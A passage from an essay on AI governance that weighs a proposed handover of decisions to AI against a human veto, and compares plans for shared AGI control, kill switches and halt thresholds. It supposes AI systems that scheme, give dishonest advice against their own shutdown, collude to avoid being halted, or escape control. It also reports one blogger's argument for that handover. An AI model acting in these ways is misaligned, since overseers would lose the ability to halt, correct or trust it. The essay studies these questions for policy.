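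The newsletter Obsolete raised a different objection to Amodei's appeal to democracy. Its writer argued that a democratic process would start by asking whether to build such systems at all, a question nobody has voted on. He also pointed to the timetable. When CBS asked Amodei in September whether he would give the technology up to governments, he said he preferred some kind of joint governance by democracies, which would be "the work of years". Yet he has written that AI equivalent to a country of geniuses could arrive as soon as 2027. If both estimates are right, the system will exist before the institutions that are supposed to oversee it.

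Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, believes Amodei's denial but thinks it leaves him without a plan. He thinks most AI companies know that people don't want a handover, but none has a better idea that would last. In his view, they talk about democracy and hope that somebody, perhaps with help from the AI, works out the rest. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes having trusted AI systems monitor others and stay ahead of any that are misaligned. Even that would need a cap on the speed of progress, and Mowshowitz says Barak has no good way to set or enforce one.

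Mowshowitz knows of only one better alternative, which is not to build superintelligent AI. He hasn't found another plan that works, but he hasn't shown that every other plan must fail. His own plan shares the weakness he sees in the others, because it fails if one company or country decides to go ahead. Still, Kulveit and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in January 2025, writing that no one had a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. None of the chief executives' statements from November contains such a plan.

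### The case for giving up the veto

Few people in the November dispute would defend a handover openly, but Bentham's Bulldog (2026) does so in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. Bentham's Bulldog is a blogger who wrote the essay while a visiting scholar at Forethought, though it is a personal piece and does not represent the group's position. He opens with the last exchange of Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" and largely sides with Calvin.

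He argues that AI could be wiser, cleverer and faster than people, and that a human veto would then make decisions worse, just as letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves wouldn't improve Carlsen's play. He also thinks AI advice alone isn't enough, because people ignore advice they dislike. Past societies with a wise AI to consult might have avoided some atrocities, but he thinks they would have kept many practices that now look monstrous, and he expects the same of us.

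A veto can also cause conflict. Bentham's Bulldog worries that rivals will waste the resources of space by competing for them, and governments on Earth could similarly waste the gains from a plan for gas or water. Suppose a plan is worth 100 in total, each of ten countries can block it, and each demands 15 for its consent. The demands add up to 150, so the plan fails although everyone could have gained. Officials may also use their powers for bad reasons. In a federal judge's view, the Pentagon did so when it retaliated against Anthropic.

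The chess argument is a good one for ordinary decisions. Suppose the system gets 990 of every 1,000 large decisions right, and officials block 30% of the bad ones but also 2% of the good ones. They stop 3 bad decisions and about 20 good ones. The veto then does more harm than good unless a bad decision is nearly seven times as harmful as losing a good one. A badly placed warehouse isn't that harmful, but dismantling the last independent power grid might be. This calculation supports a veto that people use only for acts with very large or irreversible harms.

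Chess also has an agreed aim. Carlsen knows better than a beginner how to win, but a government that objects to a plan may be disputing its goal. Bentham's Bulldog replies that an AI could discover moral truths if there are any. If there aren't, it could look for a compromise between the views people would reach after careful reflection, weighted by how many would hold each one. He admits that building such an AI is a difficult technical problem.

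His largest argument concerns digital minds, conscious beings that might exist as software. He thinks they could vastly outnumber people, and that humans in charge might neglect or mistreat them. Giving them political rights would gradually transfer most decisions to AI by ordinary liberal means. If such minds exist, their suffering would matter a great deal. But anyone who could copy them could create millions of voters overnight, so letting them vote might give power to whoever ran the computers. Governments could protect their welfare by law without giving them the final say.

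### The case for keeping it

People who want to keep the veto usually appeal to self-government, which some theories count as part of welfare itself. Bentham's Bulldog answers that democracy may be valuable only because it tends to produce good decisions. He points out that voters already hand power to representatives and that children can't vote. But neither group gives up power permanently, because voters can dismiss their representatives at the next election and children can vote once they grow up.

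Being able to take power back matters even to someone who cares only about results. Suppose a handover has an 80% chance of making the world better by 10 points a year and a 20% chance of making it worse by 30 points a year, and people find out which after 20 years. Over a century, the expected gains compared with keeping human control are as follows.

| Choice | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Hand over now, with no way back | 200 |
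| Wait 20 years, then hand over only if it would go well | 640 |
| Hand over now, and take power back after 20 years if it goes badly | 680 |

A reversible handover is worth slightly more than waiting, which supports Bentham's Bulldog's suggestion that an early handover should include a legal process for people to retake control. But if the chance that the process works is *r*, the reversible handover is worth 200 + 480*r*, which is better than waiting only if *r* is above about 92%. A system with bad aims is also the least likely to give power back.

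Bentham's Bulldog would dispute the middle row. He denies that keeping power in human hands is the cautious choice, because people have also locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. He is right about the history, and a serious risk of such lock-in during the 20 years would make waiting less attractive. The example also assumes that people can learn whether a system is trustworthy without putting it in charge, which may not be possible. Still, bad governments have often ended because human rulers died, quarrelled or lost the support of their armies, and an AI that ran the economy and the police would have none of these weaknesses.

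He concedes more than his title suggests. Before a handover, he wants strong evidence that AI isn't scheming, a period of testing on less important decisions, and systems whose preferences are stable but can still change for good reasons. He says current models lack that stability. He also offers a compromise in which people keep full control of the solar system and AI decides what happens to the rest of the universe. People would then keep their veto over the entire world economy.

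His safeguards also depend on somebody applying them at a specific point. He expects even a gradual handover to involve distinct decisions, such as whether to give AI control of the legal system, when people could check whether his requirements are met. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process with no such point. Politicians ask AI which laws to pass, later how to word them, and eventually what the existing law means. Each request is reasonable, and nobody votes on a transfer of power. Officials keep the right to refuse but use it about as rarely as Poland's clerks did.

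## Who would hold the switch: proposals for shared control of an AGI

Who gets a veto over an AGI may depend on who builds the first one, so several researchers have already proposed ways to share control of it. They disagree about who should own it, who should vote on its decisions, and who should be able to stop it.

### From first project to world government

Forethought argues that the first AGI project could become a world government. Somebody has to choose the values and rules the AGI follows, and the obvious candidate is the board of the project that built it. The board would also settle unclear cases and approve changes. If the AGI then quickly became far more capable than people, the board would control a system that could raise an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed, and prevent anyone else from building one as capable.

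An AGI project could end up governing the world only if its progress is fast, continues for a long time, and doesn't need outside help. The likelihood also depends on who runs the project. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to end up governing the world, because its home government can watch it and take it over. A government's own project has no such supervisor, although other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment to get a copy of the model.

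A country might also come to dominate without an army. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) points out that when countries grow at the same steady rate, their shares of world output don't change. With AGI, a country could spend its output on more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output, so growth could speed up as the economy got larger. The essay models this as

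*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is an economy's starting output and *k* sets the pace. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so a larger economy always grows faster. Suppose *k* is 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 6 and 4.

| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Larger country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| 10 | 15 | 6.7 | 69% |
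| 15 | 60 | 10 | 86% |
| 16 | 150 | 11.1 | 93% |

Before the end of year 17 the larger economy becomes infinite, so the equation is only a guide to the direction of change.

Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world would outgrow it if they had the same technology and formed a trading bloc. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought thinks the United States could reach about 70% if AI gave it a lead like Britain's in the industrial revolution, and notes that the United States and its allies together already have more than half.

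Copying is a more serious problem for a country trying to outgrow the rest. Followers can buy a robot and take it apart, or train their own models on the leader's. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Forethought concludes that the leader could probably outgrow everyone else, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong copy argues that leaks and spying will fall sharply once AIs replace human researchers, because no human will know the secrets. That might protect the AI itself, but not the products. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so an American AGI would have to share a lot of know-how to use them.

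### How long a lead lasts

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models a contest between a leading economy and a follower. The leader starts three months to two years ahead in the quality of its AI, its use of AI and its hardware. The gap can then widen, since better AI may help to build still better AI, developers may learn from wide use how to improve it, and extra income may pay for more chips. Copying and slow investment tend to narrow the gap.

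The two economies converged in about 20% of the simulations, and a longer head start barely changed that figure. The leader reached 100 times the follower's income within 20 years in 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how fast investment could move. In 96% of the runs that reached this gap, the lead in AI technology was self-reinforcing, a process called an intelligence explosion.

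These percentages are not forecasts, because about 62% of the model's runs assumed an intelligence explosion from the start. One parameter determines whether a lead in technology shrinks or compounds, and any value above zero makes it compound. Sytsma drew that parameter at random from between −0.30 and 0.50, with every value equally likely.

Sytsma's comparison of early and late responses is more useful. He let the follower act once the leader's income was five times its own. A strong response restricted the leader's hardware and slowed its AI progress. It prevented the 100-fold gap in 93% of the extreme cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of those with one. Acting earlier raised the success rate in the explosion cases to about 25%. The model leaves out alliances and AI that escapes control, but its results give countries a reason to bargain for a share of control before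 anyone is far ahead.

### Four proposals side by side

Governments have at least four plans to choose from. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project run by a coalition of democracies. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, proposes leaving AGI to companies in which anyone can invest. Another 2026 proposal would put most of the world's advanced computing under one international body. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, want governments to build the means to halt AI development and then to halt it.

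| Plan | Who owns the system | Who votes | Who can halt it | What happens to non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International project | Governments, companies and other investors | Countries, by shareholding, with 52% for the United States | Leaders of all nine founding countries have access to kill switches | Benefits if they stop training advanced models, exclusion from AI-related trade if they don't |
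| Open global investment | Shareholders worldwide | Shareholders, some with more votes per share | The host government, and possibly a group of countries with keys | They can buy shares and regulate AI products at home |
| International computing body | The body controls most advanced computing | Member states | The body, or about 30% of its members, or one state by force | Pressure to join, including threats of intervention |
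| Off switch and halt | Existing owners, under inspection | The United States and China at first | The coalition | Sanctions, chip controls and disruption of dangerous projects |

### Nine founders and one majority

Forethought models its proposed AGI project on Intelsat, a consortium of governments that built a worldwide satellite network and gave members votes in proportion to what they invested. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to chipmaking. The United States would own 52%, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing. Other governments, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries would vote.

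Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has by itself. Major ones, including the AGI's basic goals and when to deploy it, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The smaller founders depend on the second requirement. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would have 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5%, enough to meet the two-thirds requirement alone. Any four founders could still block a major decision by withholding their agreement. But the draft treaty attached to the proposal mentions only the two-thirds requirement, so the smaller founders have reason to clarify this before signing.

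The physical safeguards are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project. Half the computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and at least six founders would be needed to unlock it. This requirement limits who can start a copy, but only a kill switch would stop one that is already running.

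The main objection is that nine countries would decide for everyone. Forethought concedes that this is unjust to most of the world, but replies that the likely alternative is the United States deciding alone. It adds in its note on world government that going from one ruler to 100 million voters multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while including all 8 billion people multiplies it by only about another 80. This is a reasonable argument about avoiding dictatorship, but it doesn't help a country outside the project. That country would have a promise that nobody will use AI against its sovereignty, and no switch to use if somebody did. If an AGI ran the economy, exclusion from AI-related trade would mean exclusion from nearly all trade.

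Forethought proposes temporary terms, to be replaced by a permanent agreement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. By then, the outsiders might be bargaining with a project that already supplies their food and electricity. They would do better to settle some of the permanent terms at the start, including their right to a switch.

### A company that anyone can buy into

Bostrom prefers using existing property rights and company law to waiting for a treaty. In his fullest example, a listed American company develops AGI and sells shares to people and governments everywhere, including America's rivals. No single foreign country could own more than, say, 20%. The American government could still forbid an unsafe product or shut down development, but it would promise not to seize the company.

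The obvious problem with Bostrom's proposal for world share ownership is that votes follow money, and the richest 1% own almost half the world's wealth. Bostrom replies that the alternatives could be worse, since a project owned by the American state would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. On the Gini coefficient, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person has everything, he puts such a project at about 0.96 and world share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92.

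Those figures describe ownership, but far fewer people could have control. Bostrom suggests, only as an illustration, three classes of shares with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. If the public owned a million one-vote shares and the founders owned 2,000 of the 1,000-vote shares, the founders would receive 0.2% of the profits but have two thirds of the votes. He says votes should ideally be spread widely too, but the model doesn't require it.

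He also describes a kill switch that a group of countries could share. Each country gets a secret key and regularly sends a signed message to the company's data centres, which keep running only while enough messages arrive. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six could stop the data centres by not sending their messages.

Under this scheme the machines stop unless officials keep sending the message, whereas under a 72-hour review window a plan goes ahead unless officials object. But officials would probably get tired of sending the message by hand, and if they let software send it, their silence would again count as consent.

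Bostrom designed the switch to protect foreign investors from expropriation by the American government, not from the AGI. Shareholders may also be reluctant to use it. Suppose a country's pension fund has $100 billion in the company and a halt would cut the share price by 30%. Its government would have to explain a $30 billion loss to pensioners to prevent a harm that might fall on somebody else. Wide ownership gives more people a reason to protect the company, as Bostrom wants, but they would also want to protect it from a justified halt.

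### One body with most of the computing power

The 2026 proposal for an international body is meant to address the concern that governments can't verify each other's promises while advanced chips are scattered around the world. It would move most of these chips to a few monitored sites. The body would develop AI there, restrict access for members that broke the rules, and share the resulting technology among the rest.

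Members would have remote off-switches that the body couldn't overrule. The suggested threshold for a shutdown is about 30% of members, low enough that a few powerful states couldn't protect a dangerous project by refusing to vote against it. If the switches failed, a state could attack the data centres, which would be far from cities to limit deaths.

A body with that much computing power could become the world government that other countries fear. The proposal replies that competition would concentrate power anyway, probably in fewer hands and with no switch. The member states' separate powers would then be the check on the body. That reply is fair if the switches stay independent of the body, but a body with the world's best AI would also be unusually good at finding flaws in them.

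The threat of attack is harder to defend. In an economy run by one AGI, remote data centres would schedule food deliveries to the cities, so destroying those centres would hurt people thousands of miles away. Announcing that a rival's project may justify an attack could push reluctant countries to join, as the proposal intends, but could also start the war it is supposed to prevent.

### Stopping before there is a system to veto

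MIRI's plan would intervene much earlier. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) use "off switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means of halting dangerous AI work on demand. They want governments to build it now and expect that governments will later need to halt this work, perhaps for decades, until researchers can show that it is safe to continue. People who think the danger is exaggerated could still support building the switch, since having one doesn't commit anybody to using it.

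*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts rules that would ban training runs using more than 10²⁴ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Forethought's draft treaty sets its limit at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher. Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, powerful AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. People could go on using the AI they already had.

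A fixed limit would become less effective as methods improved. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two thirds a year, then after six years a legal training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes about 7 × 10²⁶ today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better methods, which governments would find much harder to inspect than a building full of chips.

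Proponents of such an agreement admit that the political will for it doesn't exist and that it would give up real benefits. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is far more risk than governments accept from nuclear power or any other industry. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% will think the agreement gives up too much, so much of the disagreement is about how likely extinction is.

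The plan's timing is a great advantage for the veto, because governments would halt development before anyone depended on the system. Halting would delay new medicines and hurt investors, but the shops would stay stocked. Governments could bear this much more easily than stopping an AGI that already ran their farms and ports. At first, only the United States and China would form the executive council, though other countries might join later.

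### How many keys it should take

Every plan that shares a switch has to settle how many of its holders must act together. Suppose there are nine veto-holders. Each decides independently, acting with probability 0.6 when a halt is needed and 0.02 when it isn't. (These are assumed numbers.) If *m* of them must agree, the chance of a halt is

Σ C(9, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)⁹⁻ʲ, for *j* from *m* to 9

where *p* is 0.6 or 0.02 and C(9, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* holders out of nine.

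| Holders who must agree | Chance of a needed halt | Chance of a false halt | Chance of a needed halt if six holders never act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 17% | 94% |
| 2 | 99.6% | 1.3% | 65% |
| 3 | 97.5% | 0.06% | 22% |
| 5 | 73% | Almost zero | 0% |
| 6 | 48% | Almost zero | 0% |

A rule of three looks best on the first two figures. With 50 false alarms a year, a rule of one would cause about eight unnecessary halts annually. If each lasted three days and fallback capacity were 20%, together they would cost about $4.6 trillion, on the assumptions used earlier for a halt. A rule of three would cause one unnecessary halt about every 33 years.

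A majority rule misses more than a quarter of the needed halts, and a two-thirds rule, which requires six of the nine, misses more than half. Requiring a supermajority is a sensible protection against starting something dangerous, as in Forethought's rule for deploying a model, but it also makes something dangerous harder to stop. Bostrom's example of a halt by any two thirds of the key-holders has this weakness, while the computing body's 30% threshold comes to three of nine.

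All this assumes that the nine holders judge separately. If they all ask the coordinating system whether to halt it and follow its answer, they will always agree. The needed halt then comes 60% of the time and a false one 2% of the time, however many holders the rule requires. Compared with separate judgments, a rule of six produces the needed halt more often, but a rule of three produces it less often and also causes more false halts.

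Even 60% is optimistic, because it assumes that the system gives honest advice about its own faults. If it always advises against a halt, the chance of a halt is zero. The last column of the table covers an intermediate case, in which six holders rely on the system and never act, and three judge for themselves. A rule of three then succeeds only if all three independent holders act, and a rule of five can't succeed. Governments that expect some holders to lose their independence should therefore choose a lower threshold than the first two figures suggest, perhaps two, and accept more false halts.

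### Several systems instead of one

A rival system would give veto-holders another source of advice. Suppose any three of the nine holders can order a halt, and each follows the advice of an AI system. If a single dangerous system advised all nine and falsely told them that all was well, the chance of a halt would be zero. Now suppose three systems advise three holders each, and only one system is dangerous and dishonest. If each of the other two independently recommends a halt with probability 0.6, there is an 84% chance that at least one does so and its three holders order the halt.

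Rival systems would also provide fallback capacity. In the earlier estimate, halting a single system for 30 days with 20% fallback cost $5.5 trillion. If three systems each coordinated a third of the economy, and the other two could take over half of a halted system's work, halting one for 30 days would cost about $0.9 trillion. A government could then justify the halt if it averted a risk of about 2% of losing $50 trillion, compared with 11% before. But competing systems would have little reason to keep spare trucks and power stations idle for each other, so governments would have to require it and pay for it.

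Both advantages disappear if the systems collude. Each could advise against halting the others in return for the same favour. Shared blind spots might have the same effect even without an agreement.

Competition also makes a careful developer less able to stop. Bostrom's plan works with one company or several, and he doesn't choose between them. If AGI is an ordinary technology, he expects competition to bring faster progress and lower prices. If AGI could escape control, the leading company may need to pause for months to test it, but can't risk that if a less cautious rival is close behind. A government that halted its own country's system would face the same pressure, so it might be afraid to use even an excellent switch.

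Separate AGIs could also bring their owners into conflict. The Core Central team chose a single AGI because they feared that people would suffer if two disagreed. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in several possible futures. They consider it high where countries restrain each other by threatening sabotage, medium where private companies compete with little regulation, and low under the halt they propose. These ratings are judgments, and enforcing a halt against a nuclear power might be more dangerous than their rating suggests.

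Rivals can avoid an all-out race to AGI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that such a race rests on the belief that whoever finishes first will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Drawing on the Cold War, it recommends that the United States concentrate on resilience and deterrence, so that the country could withstand a rival reaching AGI first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a game and finds that cooperation can become possible once the players account for risks that build up for all of them, such as misuse or loss of control.

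Governments could get much of the benefit of several systems by keeping a second, less capable one, built by different people from different data. It would need to be good enough to check the main system's advice and to run food, water, power and hospitals for a few months. Nobody would use it to compete for markets, which would remove some of the pressure to race. Governments would have to let it run part of the economy regularly, though, to find out whether it works before they switch the main system off.
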